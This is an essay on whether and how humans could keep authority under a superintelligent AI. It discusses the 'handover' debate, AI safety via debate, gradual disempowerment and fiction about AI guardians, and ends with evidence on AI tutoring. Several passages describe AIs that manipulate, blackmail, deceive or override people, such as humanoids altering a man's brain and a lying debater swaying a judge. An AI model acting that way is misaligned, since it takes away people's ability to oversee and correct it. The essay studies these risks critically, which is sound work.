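*AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, Axios, 25 November 2026) reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, believed humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. The reasoning resembles the usual argument for self-driving cars. Once statistics show that machines drive more safely than people, it makes sense for people to drive much less, and refusing to hand over the driving may even be unethical. An Anthropic spokesperson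 answered that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Leaders of rival companies had already spoken against a handover. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) also quotes him as finding it hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. The two remarks sound more like a case against building such a system than a plan for sharing control with it. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Elon Musk's position comes closest to the hope that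 people will grow. Although he expects superintelligence to leave humans "like pet Labradors", he has also backed technology to boost the brain with computers.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei opposes AI governing society but distinguishes this from AI completing tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He thinks having AI complete such tasks is clearly desirable in many cases, though he would slow or stop some of it. Castro adds that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which faster decisions would not justify giving up self-determination. Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building the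 same kinds of products as everyone else.

The line between completing tasks and governing is hard to draw. Designing a cancer drug is a task, but deciding which cancers to spend money on is closer to government, and an AI that designed all the drugs would have a lot of influence over that decision. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people, which would surely count as governing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply did not address his earlier remarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the reply consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks readers could reasonably infer support for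 a handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit.

Some people defend a handover openly. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that, and when most of humanity would get to consent. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation of a handover a "silent consensus". He thinks people share this expectation because they believe a handover is inevitable, whether or not they believe it is good. Mowshowitz complains that opponents of a handover have no workable alternative. The only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad is to avoid building superintelligence. Anyone who expects superintelligence to exist anyway needs to explain what would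 keep people in charge.

### Ways to keep a say

One proposal is to let people set the goals and experts choose the methods, as the political philosopher Thomas Christiano has defended for democracies. Suppose a town's voters tell an AI to halve deaths on the roads. It could lower the speed limits, ban private cars or imprison everyone who has ever been caught speeding. The voters would care very much which it chose, so they have other goals they did not state. They may discover some of these only when they see what a plan would require them to give up, so the AI would have to keep coming back to them with options. Whoever draws up the options has a great deal of power, so the voters would be safer if more than one AI did it.

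Using a veto takes less intelligence, because someone can refuse a plan she could never have devised. But she needs some idea of what she is refusing, which Conitzer's ants lacked because they could not tell a drug from a poison. A veto also favours existing arrangements, so it helps little if the AI has already made them. Legislatures sometimes pass laws with a sunset clause, which makes the law lapse on a fixed date unless they renew it. If an AI's powers lapsed in the same way, it would have to persuade people to extend them, and people who were confused or suspicious could let them lapse by doing nothing.

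Rights that the AI may not override would protect even people who understand nothing about a decision. A right to refuse medical treatment would settle the case of Ruth, the retired bus driver, whatever the AI thought of her reasons. But rights need enforcement. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) opens with James Madison's question of whether "parchment barriers" would be enough against "the encroaching spirit of power". Madison thought they would not, and wanted branches of government with the means and motive to resist one another. A superintelligence stronger than all human institutions together would face no such resistance, except perhaps from other AIs. Most rights also cover decisions about a person's own life, so they don't settle who makes shared decisions.

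AI advisers could represent people in those decisions. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that argue faithfully for people's interests and can keep up when events move too fast for humans. Ruth's adviser might read a nine-thousand-page transport plan and tell her that it would close the depot where her friends work, so that she would know enough to object.

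An adviser this useful could also change what she wants. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots, points out that people can act effectively on values that are not authentically their own, for instance after being manipulated. Even an honest adviser would have to decide whether to depart from her instructions. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them his judgement as well as his effort. If Ruth's adviser votes as she asks, it will repeat her mistakes. If it votes as she would on reflection, it is applying extrapolated volition to one person, which has all the same problems as applying it to everyone. She should at least be able to choose her adviser and dismiss it. If the steward built and maintained the adviser, it would have a conflict of interest.

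People also need somewhere to take their objections, since on Pettit's account power stops being arbitrary only when they can contest it effectively. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Ireland has shown that such bodies can handle difficult questions. From late 2016, an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens spent five weekends on the country's abortion law and recommended liberalizing it. In a 2018 referendum, about two-thirds of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. Assembly members without medical or legal training could hear doctors and lawyers disagree in terms they understood. An assembly that questioned a superintelligence would need other witnesses able to contradict its answers.

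Some proposals would make sharing easier by not creating a ruler. Microsoft AI wants its systems to specialize in particular fields, with real limits on their autonomy. Aguirre favours powerful tools under human control, and would allow more "sovereign" systems only after humanity as a whole had deliberately chosen them and knew how to build them safely. Both proposals would give up some of what a superintelligence could do. They apply only before one is built, so they would not help people already living under a steward.

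### Equal votes for unequal people

Democracies already give equal votes to people of very unequal ability. The philosopher Jason Brennan thinks this is a mistake. In *Against Democracy* (2016) he defends epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, and compares voters to a jury. A defendant has a right not to be imprisoned by jurors who ignored the evidence or failed to understand it. Brennan argues that citizens likewise have a right not to have incompetent people make high-stakes decisions for them. Most voters know little about politics, and they have little reason to learn because a single vote almost never changes the result. The remedies he considers include an exam for voters, extra votes for the better informed, and a council of experts that could veto bad laws.

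By Brennan's reasoning, a steward should probably have all the votes, since even the best-informed human would look incompetent beside it. He was comparing humans with one another, but his argument gives no obvious reason to limit the comparison to humans.

David Estlund, who coined the word "epistocracy", accepts in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that some people know better than others how to govern, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. He imagines replying to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor who knows that her neighbour should exercise has no right to make him do it. For Estlund, political authority needs a justification that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Any group selected for its knowledge may also have biases that nobody has identified, so other people can reasonably refuse to be ruled by it.

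The reply about bosses applies to an AI as much as to a professor, but the worry about hidden biases might fade. It would be very reasonable in the AI's first year, when people knew only that a company had trained it, but less so after a century of excellent decisions. Estlund also thinks fairness alone doesn't justify democracy, because tossing a coin would be equally fair. He requires that democratic decisions tend to be better than random ones. If people voting on the future of a galaxy did no better than the coin, his case for letting them vote would be in doubt. So even a leading defender of equal votes requires some competence, though far less than capability parity.

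### Support instead of guardianship

Disability law goes further in separating authority from ability. Under traditional guardianship, a guardian makes decisions for a person with a severe cognitive disability. In supported decision-making, the person chooses people she trusts to explain her options and help her express what she wants, but she makes the decision herself. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) requires governments to recognize that people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and to provide the support these people need to use it.

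Jenny Hatch, a woman with Down syndrome in Virginia, had to live in group homes although she wanted to live with two friends who had given her a job. In 2013 a judge let her move in with them. He made them her guardians for only one year and told them to help her make her own decisions. Hatch's wishes counted without her having to become better at reasoning first, whereas Yudkowsky's plan would let direct votes take over only once people were wise enough.

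The committee that monitors the convention said in 2014 that when supporters cannot find out what a person wants, they should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not their own view of her interests. Many psychiatrists and some governments think this goes too far, for example when someone in an acute psychosis refuses treatment.

The comparison is encouraging for people who live under a superintelligence, but it depends on safeguards they might lack. A supporter can easily push the person he is helping towards the choice he prefers. Hatch could complain about her friends to a judge who understood the world about as well as they did and could probably tell if they were manipulating her, but no human judge could be confident of detecting manipulation by a superintelligence. Most supported decisions also concern someone's own home, money or medical care. The convention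 protects the right to vote as well, but voters with disabilities share that power with millions of others, so nobody applying it has had to decide what to do when the whole electorate needs support from the same source.

### Checking a proof and checking a policy

People can sometimes check work that they could not have done. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the newsletter Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge guided the AI through the proof until, in a phrase that Giella quotes, "Claude began to leave me in awe". The proof came to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann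 Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib. Reading it at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take about sixteen years.

Nobody had to read the whole proof, because Lean's fairly small core program checks whether each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and the steps before it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) confirmed both the proof and a shorter version of 76,000 lines, which appeared on 25 November, with his own computer checks.

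Humans still had to check that the theorem proved was the Riemann hypothesis, because a flawless proof of something slightly different would have been useless. They also had to confirm that no extra assumption had slipped in and that the checking program was sound. These checks take expertise, but much less than finding the proof did, so they are a good example of how people can be competent enough to take part without being as capable as the prover. Few people understand why the hypothesis is true, but because of these checks everyone can rely on it. The prover's motives don't affect whether a proof is valid, so a valid proof from a keeper is as reliable as one from a steward.

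Policies are much harder to check. An AI might advise a coastal city of 300,000 people to move inland before the sea rises. The residents would disagree about what would make the move a success, so there would be no theorem to state. Some would count the lives saved, while others would never forgive the loss of the old harbour. A computer could confirm that the advice follows from the AI's model of the sea, but not that the model is accurate. The results would take decades to appear, and Rost's doubts about judging a superintelligence by its record would apply to them. The AI's motives matter because it could choose assumptions that led to the conclusion it wanted.

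The residents could check parts of such a plan by asking the AI to predict flood levels for specific dates, and by moving one district first, with the option of going back. They could also have a second AI criticize the plan. *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Amodei, proposes that two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Each challenges the other's weakest claim until the dispute comes down to one small point that the judge can settle. In an idealized mathematical model, a judge who can only check a short proof can settle problems in the class NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle problems in PSPACE, a class that includes NP and that most computer scientists think is much larger.

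The model assumes that the judge decides the final small point correctly, but a real judge might side with a liar who is more persuasive. Some disputes also could not be reduced to a small point. Two AIs could narrow an argument about the height of a sea wall to one measurement, but no measurement would settle how much the harbour is worth. Residents do not need superhuman intelligence to answer that, because it depends on what they care about.

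### Authority that becomes a rubber stamp

Even good arrangements for sharing power might decay. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have served their people partly because they needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work, most tax revenue would come from AI, and an automated police force would have no officers who might refuse an order. People would still vote, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and how to interpret existing ones.

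This can happen without any AI seizing power. Each step saves money or improves a service, and a country that refuses it may fall behind its rivals. The remedies can make matters worse. For example, taxing AI profits to support everyone would give people an income, but it would also give the state new power over them. Kulveit and colleagues expect rules that require human oversight to be mostly stopgaps, because the more such rules cost, the harder companies will try to avoid them.

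*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how formal authority could become a rubber stamp. Each time an institution bypasses human judgement, people become less able to exercise it, until they still have votes but lack the expertise and standing to contest anything. A minister who approves forty AI recommendations a day may read them all at first, but ten years later she may have nobody left in her department who could write an alternative.

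Something similar happened in chess. In 1998, a year after losing to the computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult computers. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that how well people worked with a computer could matter more than how well they played chess. For some years people cited such teams as evidence that humans would always have something to add. Then the programs became so strong that a human who overruled them was more likely to make the move worse than better. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use computers, nearly all games now end in draws.

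Chess is a poor guide to politics because its aim is fixed. A computer can find the best move because everyone agrees on what winning is, but a city has to decide what it wants. Chess players also kept the game for themselves by banning computer help from ordinary tournaments, which they could do safely because nobody dies of a bad move. A hospital that banned its best surgeon to preserve a role for the others would have to justify that decision to its patients.

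*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation through which the law could deal with AI agents, replies to Kulveit and colleagues that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This does not answer the worry that humans will keep these powers but be unable to use them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) more usefully distinguishes delegation from permanent disempowerment. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. They are permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. On this view, the minister can approve as many recommendations as she likes, as long as her successor could stop doing so. That requires some people to stay in practice, as airline pilots do by occasionally flying manually.

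Others doubt that the decline will happen as predicted. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Anyone who asks how people should live with a superintelligence already assumes this too. Ball argued in a lecture at Harvard that someone told five or ten years ago what AI can do today would have predicted much more unemployment and disempowerment than there has been. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he admitted that he could be wrong, particularly if companies run by AI begin to outcompete those run by people. His evidence also comes from a period when AI still depended heavily on people.

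A steward could prevent much of this decline. Kulveit and colleagues say competition drives it, and an AI that already held most of the power would have few competitors. It could work more slowly, explain itself and let its powers lapse unless people renewed them. A republican would still object, because people would owe their authority to the AI's restraint. People would also need to know enough to use that authority without soon relying on the AI to tell them how to vote on its proposals. Ball hopes that by using AI to question the world people can become "not a transhuman, but a man expanded". How much they would have to grow depends on how much of its work the AI could put into a form they could check.

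## Kind guardians in fiction

Nobody has yet lived under a superintelligence, so the fullest accounts of what that would be like are fictional. Novelists have been writing about kind guardians since at least the 1940s, and some of their stories work well as thought experiments. The novelist decides what the guardian wants and can do, then follows the people who live under it.

### Why so few people become Minds

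The Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture don't stop people from growing, though Yudkowsky complains that they leave people nothing important to do. In his 1994 essay *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks writes that nothing in the Culture is compulsory. Some citizens choose biological immortality over the usual lifespan of four centuries, and others have their personalities copied into AIs. Genetic changes make the average person significantly, though not immensely, cleverer at birth than she would otherwise have been. Education lasts until death, and a parent who denies a child the chance of it is considered guilty of maltreatment.

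In Banks's Culture novels, a few eccentrics even become Minds, which other citizens consider rather rude. Readers of *Amputation of Destiny* wondered why everyone else didn't do the same, since they only had to ask. Banks's explanation, in *In conversation with David Conyers* (2011), is that the Culture had already gone through a phase of uploading and exotic bodies. Machines built from scratch would always be better at that sort of thing, so most people went back to being recognizably human, the one thing machines couldn't do better.

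This is a good reason to stop competing with Minds, but people might want to grow without competing. Bostrom expected his gifted prisoners to keep improving without rivals. It is also unclear why a person who became a Mind would be worse at it than the others, unless starting as a human is a lasting handicap. Banks's other reason was that putting all this experimentation in the Culture's past would keep his stories from dating. That was sensible for a novelist, but it isn't evidence about what people would choose.

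The Culture's citizens share authority to some extent. Anyone may propose a referendum, and every citizen, human or machine, has one vote. In *Look to Windward* (2000), a man wants to run cable cars across a wilderness. The Mind in charge of the habitat declines to build them but lends him the factories to build them himself. When protesters start taking the pylons down, the residents hold a long series of votes, including votes on who may vote, and let him finish if he promises not to build cable cars anywhere else. The whole Culture also voted on whether to fight a war, and many of those who lost the vote broke away.

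However, machines usually carry out these decisions, and several characters in the novels suspect that the Minds also influence the votes. Starships don't need a crew, and Banks describes the status of the people aboard as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". He told Conyers that humans in a way give the Minds a reason to live and something to do. That would make the Minds partly keepers, who would lose something if everyone they looked after became a Mind. They don't seem to discourage people from doing so, but they have little need to if people's neighbours already consider it rude.

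### Care that forbids risk

People in the Culture can get hurt. In *Consider Phlebas* (1987), a young woman falls while mountain climbing and lies in pain for a day. The robot guardians in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), called humanoids, would never have let her climb. Their directive is to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They take over all the work in a small town and soon forbid people to drive or even shave themselves. The main character's daughter gives up the violin because she will never play as well as a humanoid.

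The humanoids' inventor, Sledge, built them to prevent war after his discoveries led to weapons that devastated his planet. He tries and fails to destroy the machine that directs them. They operate on his brain, and he wakes up cheerful, convinced that he only imagined inventing them.

The humanoids are sincere, and nobody in their care goes hungry. But they count only injury and unhappiness as harm, so they have no reason to let anyone grow. They also have a strong reason to prevent it, because learning can involve a risk of injury, as when a child learns to use a knife.

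The supercomputer in Roger Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, published online in 2002, gives people much more freedom. Prime Intellect must not harm people or let them come to harm. It gains control over matter and gives everyone whatever they ask for except death. It saves Caroline, who is over a hundred, from dying of cancer. She then spends centuries having herself killed in elaborate ways, and it revives her each time. Prime Intellect has also wiped out alien civilizations in case they ever threatened people, which is the kind of crime Luck wanted a superintelligence to prevent.

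Caroline can have any life she likes, but nothing she does in it has lasting consequences. She and the designer of the computer, Prime Intellect, eventually cause it to collapse and start again in a wilderness, where people can die. They don't ask the rest of humanity whether they want to go back, so Caroline imposes her idea of a good life on everyone, just as Prime Intellect did.

### Growth in return for service

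In David Brin's Uplift novels, which began with *Sundiver* (1980), older species called patrons raise animals to intelligence by breeding and genetic engineering. The raised species, called clients, must then serve their patrons, typically for 100,000 years, before they are free and may raise clients of their own. Humans apparently developed without a patron, which other species find hard to believe, and have already raised chimpanzees and dolphins. They treat both more generously than the law requires, and a dolphin commands the starship in *Startide Rising* (1983).

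Helping others grow until they are independent is normal in Brin's galaxies. In *The Uplift War* (1987), examiners from a galactic institute test whether the chimpanzees may move up a stage. Mill never proposed such an outside judge for the peoples he thought unready to govern themselves. The novel also includes a warning against haste. Some 50,000 years earlier, a species whose uplift had gone badly received a planet of its own, lost its intelligence and hunted the large animals until the ecosystem nearly collapsed.

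In Brin's novels, a patron species that wanted only labour would also uplift clients, so uplift doesn't show that patrons care about them. The clients never agreed to the bargain either, because they couldn't have understood it until they had been uplifted. They owe their patrons for an education, which Locke thought parents owe their children. Even the humans decide which chimpanzees may have children, so an individual can lose the chance of a family for the sake of the species' progress.

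### Growth that leaves humanity behind

The alien Overlords in Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953) end war and poverty on Earth but keep people from travelling to the stars. They are waiting for a generation of children who will develop psychic powers and merge into the Overmind, a vast intelligence that the Overlords serve but can never join. The children grow further than people do in most fiction, but none of the adults who accepted the Overlords' care can grow with them. The parents' generation dies out, and the children destroy the Earth as they leave.

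In Ted Chiang's story *Catching crumbs from the table* (2000), written as an article in the science journal Nature, gene therapy before birth has produced "metahumans" whose science is beyond everyone else. Human scientists no longer do original research. 4gravitons' *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020) explains that they instead try to interpret the metahumans' work by taking apart their devices and observing their experiments. The story has no guardian, and humans share in the results of the work but have no say in its direction.

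Human parents of a metahuman child must either let the child link up with metahuman culture and become incomprehensible to them, or restrict the link. Chiang compares restricting it to what happened to Kaspar Hauser, a German boy who said he had grown up alone in a dark cell. Hardly any parents now choose the therapy, although nobody has banned it. According to the study guide SuperSummary, human researchers might still find a way to raise ordinary people's intelligence enough to understand metahumans, but the metahumans have shown no interest in this.

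In *Transparent Minds in Science Fiction*, Matthews (2023) finds that when humans surpass themselves in fiction, the species tends either to unite or to break apart, perhaps fatally. Clarke's children unite, while Chiang's humans and metahumans drift apart. Greg Egan's *Diaspora* (1997) suggests how a divided species might stay in touch. By the late thirtieth century, many people in the novel live as software. Those who still have biological bodies have altered themselves in so many ways that some groups cannot talk to others, and one has given up language. A community called the bridgers deliberately spans these gaps. Each bridger can talk to others who differ slightly from her, so a message can pass between people who could not understand each other directly.

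A similar chain might connect ordinary people with an AI. Mr Bloggs, who refused enhancement, could ask a slightly enhanced neighbour, who could ask someone cleverer, and so on. Something would probably get lost at each step, and Bloggs would have to trust people he could not check, but they would at least have different interests, and not all of them would serve the AI.

Authors may also send enhanced characters away because they are hard to write about. In Banks's later novels, advanced civilizations can "Sublime", which means leaving the material universe for a higher form of existence. He told Roberts (2014) that the Culture had put off Subliming because it considered the move ultimately selfish and there was still good to do. A reader of *Amputation of Destiny* called Subliming a literary dodge to avoid dealing with minds that keep improving themselves. If that is right, the many departures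 in fiction are weak evidence of whether enhanced people would really leave the rest behind.

### What counts as good faith

The stories offer very different evidence that the guardian, or whoever else holds the power, means well.

| Work | What people are offered | May they grow? | Who refuses | Evidence of good faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Culture novels | Wealth, health and long life | Yes, but few become Minds | People who leave | Honest statistics and freedom to go |
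| "With Folded Hands" | Safety and service | No | Sledge, until his operation | A built-in directive |
| *Childhood's End* | Peace and plenty | Only the last children | Protesters and a stowaway | Restraint and a kept promise |
| The Uplift novels | Intelligence, in return for service | Yes, under supervision | Humans reject the harsher customs | Law and outside examiners |
| *Diaspora* | Uploading | Yes | Many biological people | A warning that comes true |
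| *Prime Intellect* | Anything except death | They can change, but not take control | Caroline | Built-in laws |
| "Catching crumbs from the table" | Scraps of metahuman science | Only if treated before birth | Most parents | None |

Egan's novel has the clearest test of a guardian's honesty. Two software people borrow robot bodies to warn the biological population that colliding neutron stars are about to flood the Earth with radiation. They offer uploading as a way to survive, and many listeners suspect the warning is a trick to make them upload. The radiation arrives as predicted and ruins the atmosphere, which proves that the visitors were honest, but too late for most of the people who doubted them. An honest guardian would do better to build a record of smaller correct predictions first.

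The Overlords' record is excellent. They rarely use force, and their leader, who hides because he looks like the Devil, keeps his promise to show himself after fifty years. But he says nothing about the children in all that time. People who judge the Overlords by their behaviour are right that they are kind, but don't know the purpose of that kindness.

Banks told Roberts that he wanted the Culture to be able to prove, not just assert, that it was generally doing right when it interfered in other societies. He added in *In conversation with Andrew J Wilson* that it never fiddles the statistics and wants nothing for itself except some peace of mind. But the statistics presumably come from the Minds, and they cover societies as a whole. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a drone, one of the Culture's smaller robots, blackmails a man into a dangerous mission to bring down a cruel empire. On the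 last page, the narrator reveals that it is the drone who blackmailed him and that it then went with him in disguise. The Culture could report its statistics honestly and still deceive him.

Sledge's gratitude after his operation is worthless as evidence, because the humanoids produced it. The same doubt would apply to anyone who praised a superintelligence after it had altered their brain, even if the change had made them smarter.

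### What stories can show

A story can show that a position is coherent. Banks describes a society whose people have votes, freedom to leave and a standing offer of growth, yet mostly stay as they are. Someone might think this incoherent, but Banks gives enough detail for readers to look for contradictions, and they have found some. In the comments on his essay, Yudkowsky objected that if a civilization could raise its intelligence as easily as the later novels imply, either side in the Culture's great war should have done so to win.

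Stories can also show what a position would be like to live with. A reader who agrees that a machine's superiority takes nothing away from human music may feel less sure after imagining a child putting down her violin. Similarly, enhancing the next generation first sounds reasonable, but less so when the parents in Chiang's story face that choice for their own daughter.

Fiction cannot show how likely any of this is. Banks told Conyers that the Culture mostly consists of trillions of people and machines having a wonderful time, but that this would be boring to read about, so he wrote about the trouble at its edges. Other novelists need trouble too, so the number of fictional guardians that turn out badly is better evidence of what makes a good plot than of how a superintelligence would behave.

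Vivid detail can also mislead readers. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations completely the following year. Forecasters who were asked about a break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland rated it more likely than those who were asked only about a break. But a break with an invasion can't be more likely than a break alone, since the second includes the first. A novel adds hundreds of such details, and each makes the whole story less probable but may make it easier to believe.

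A more basic objection is that human authors cannot write minds greater than their own. One reader of *Amputation of Destiny* commented that Banks had "only a human brain to run them on". When the young Vernor Vinge sent a story about a human with amplified intelligence to John W. Campbell, the editor who published "With Folded Hands", Campbell replied that Vinge could not write it and neither could anyone else.

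Authors can partly get around this by spending a month on a reply that a Mind gives in a second, and by making its plans succeed. But the resulting character is still a very quick and lucky human. As Fetlińska notes in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks’s Culture Series*, Minds are the protagonists of Banks's *Excession* (1996). They gossip and scheme much as clever people do. Because they are so human, readers may find it plausible that they enjoy human company. A real superintelligence might have no interest in it. Banks thought a human captain giving orders to a ship's AI would be as comical as a flea ordering a person about.

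The objection matters less when a story is about its human characters. Chiang describes only what the metahumans leave behind and the humans who try to make sense of it, never a metahuman's thoughts. A human author can know quite well what it is like not to understand something.

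## Education and AI tutoring

A superintelligence that wanted people to grow could start with education immediately, since teaching does not require altering anyone's brain. Researchers have measured the effects of teaching for decades, and AI already does some teaching, so the evidence here is much better than the evidence from the novels.

### Bloom's two standard deviations

In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that pupils with a personal tutor did about two standard deviations better than pupils in an ordinary class. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores are spread. A gain of one SD lifts an average pupil above about 84% of the comparison group, and a gain of two lifts her above about 98%. No country could afford a tutor for every child, so Bloom asked how else schools could get the same result.

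His figure was too high to serve as a general estimate because it came from a few short experiments in which the tutored pupils also had to master each unit before starting the next. In 2011 Kurt VanLehn reviewed many more studies and put the gain from human tutoring at about 0.8 SD. Software that responded to each step of a pupil's work did almost as well. Programmes outside the laboratory achieve less. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites a pooled estimate of 0.29 SD for structured human tutoring, which would move an average pupil past about 61% of the others. That is still good for education research, where the median effect across 747 randomized trials was 0.10 SD.

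### Trials in which AI tutoring helped

Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard taught 194 physics students about surface tension and fluid flow in the autumn of 2023. Each student learned one topic in class and the other from an AI tutor. The students learned significantly more from the tutor, and in less time, according to *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025). The classes were a demanding comparison, because students worked through problems together while experienced instructors gave feedback. But the researchers had prepared the tutor carefully, giving it the feedback notes they had written for the class. They also told it to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer, the American public broadcaster KQED reported.

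The World Bank tested AI tutoring in a trial of 759 secondary pupils at much poorer schools in Edo State, Nigeria. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* reports that six weeks of sessions with Microsoft Copilot raised English scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and scores on the whole assessment, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, by 0.31. Pupils in the programme stayed after school twice a week, and a teacher introduced each topic and encouraged them to reason rather than take shortcuts, according to a World Bank blog post. The control group did not attend, so some of the gain may have come from the extra hours of English rather than the AI.

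Two larger trials in 2026 produced similar gains. In Google's *Teaching with Gemini*, teachers in Sierra Leone used the Guided Learning feature in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. The trial covered 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms, and scores rose by 0.258 SD. Google was testing its own product, although it had registered the design in advance. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), lecturers built whatever AI tools they thought would suit their classes. The trial involved 7,200 students over three semesters. Students took the exams without AI, and their scores rose by 0.26 to 0.32 SD, depending on the method of analysis. Most of the lecturers required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they got the answer, but the trial was too small to show which features of the tools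 mattered.

AI tutors may already be about as good as human ones, at least for short lessons. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) gave 2,383 people an hour of AI tutoring, human tutoring or unrelated videos between two tests modelled on the GRE, a graduate school admission exam. AI and human tutoring were statistically equivalent overall, but not on the verbal section alone. People tutored by AI gained about one and a half to two more correct answers out of 27 than those who watched the videos. The cheapest AI tutor cost about seven cents a session, so the problem Bloom raised, that individual tutoring is too expensive to give most students, may be close to solved, although the gain of two standard deviations he reported has not been reproduced.

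### When the AI does the work

A trial at a large Turkish high school, also in the autumn of 2023, shows how the same technology can harm pupils' learning. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 pupils four 90-minute maths sessions. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third with a version that gave hints without revealing the answer.

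Pupils with the open chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those with only their books, but then scored 17% worse on a test without it, according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those who had used books. Withholding the answers thus largely prevented the harm but didn't teach the pupils anything extra, so a good hint can apparently help someone solve one problem without preparing them for the next.

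In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in adults after less than 15 minutes. In one experiment, some participants could consult GPT-5 while they worked on eleven fraction problems, but lost access without warning for the last three. They solved 71% of those three, compared with 77% for people who never had the AI. In an earlier experiment the gap was wider, and the AI group also skipped nearly twice as many problems, although there was no penalty for a wrong answer. That result is less reliable because the researchers excluded people who solved too few practice problems, and weak participants could avoid exclusion by copying from the AI.

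The harm was mostly among people who asked the AI for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated to begin with, though they had done about as well as the others on a test beforehand.

The losses may grow over time. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (2026), Strömberg, Lei and Wu followed 26,811 secondary pupils in a Chinese county. After pupils began using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and the time they spent on each assignment fell from 64 minutes to 45. Within six months, their monthly exam scores had fallen by 20%. About four-fifths of the users finished their homework so quickly and well that the AI was probably doing it. Users who spent as long on homework as everyone else lost very little.

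This was not a randomized trial, so pupils who were losing interest in school might have both turned to AI and done badly in exams for that reason. But Contractor and Reyes saw a similar pattern in an experiment with 211 American undergraduates, who had 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Those who could use ordinary ChatGPT scored 0.28 SD higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and 0.21 SD higher a week later, though the second result could be due to chance. Most of the users had asked the AI to explain things. A handful had it write for them and earned excellent marks for their essays, but their advantage had disappeared a week later, when everyone wrote unaided.

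### Why a caring tutor might withhold the answer

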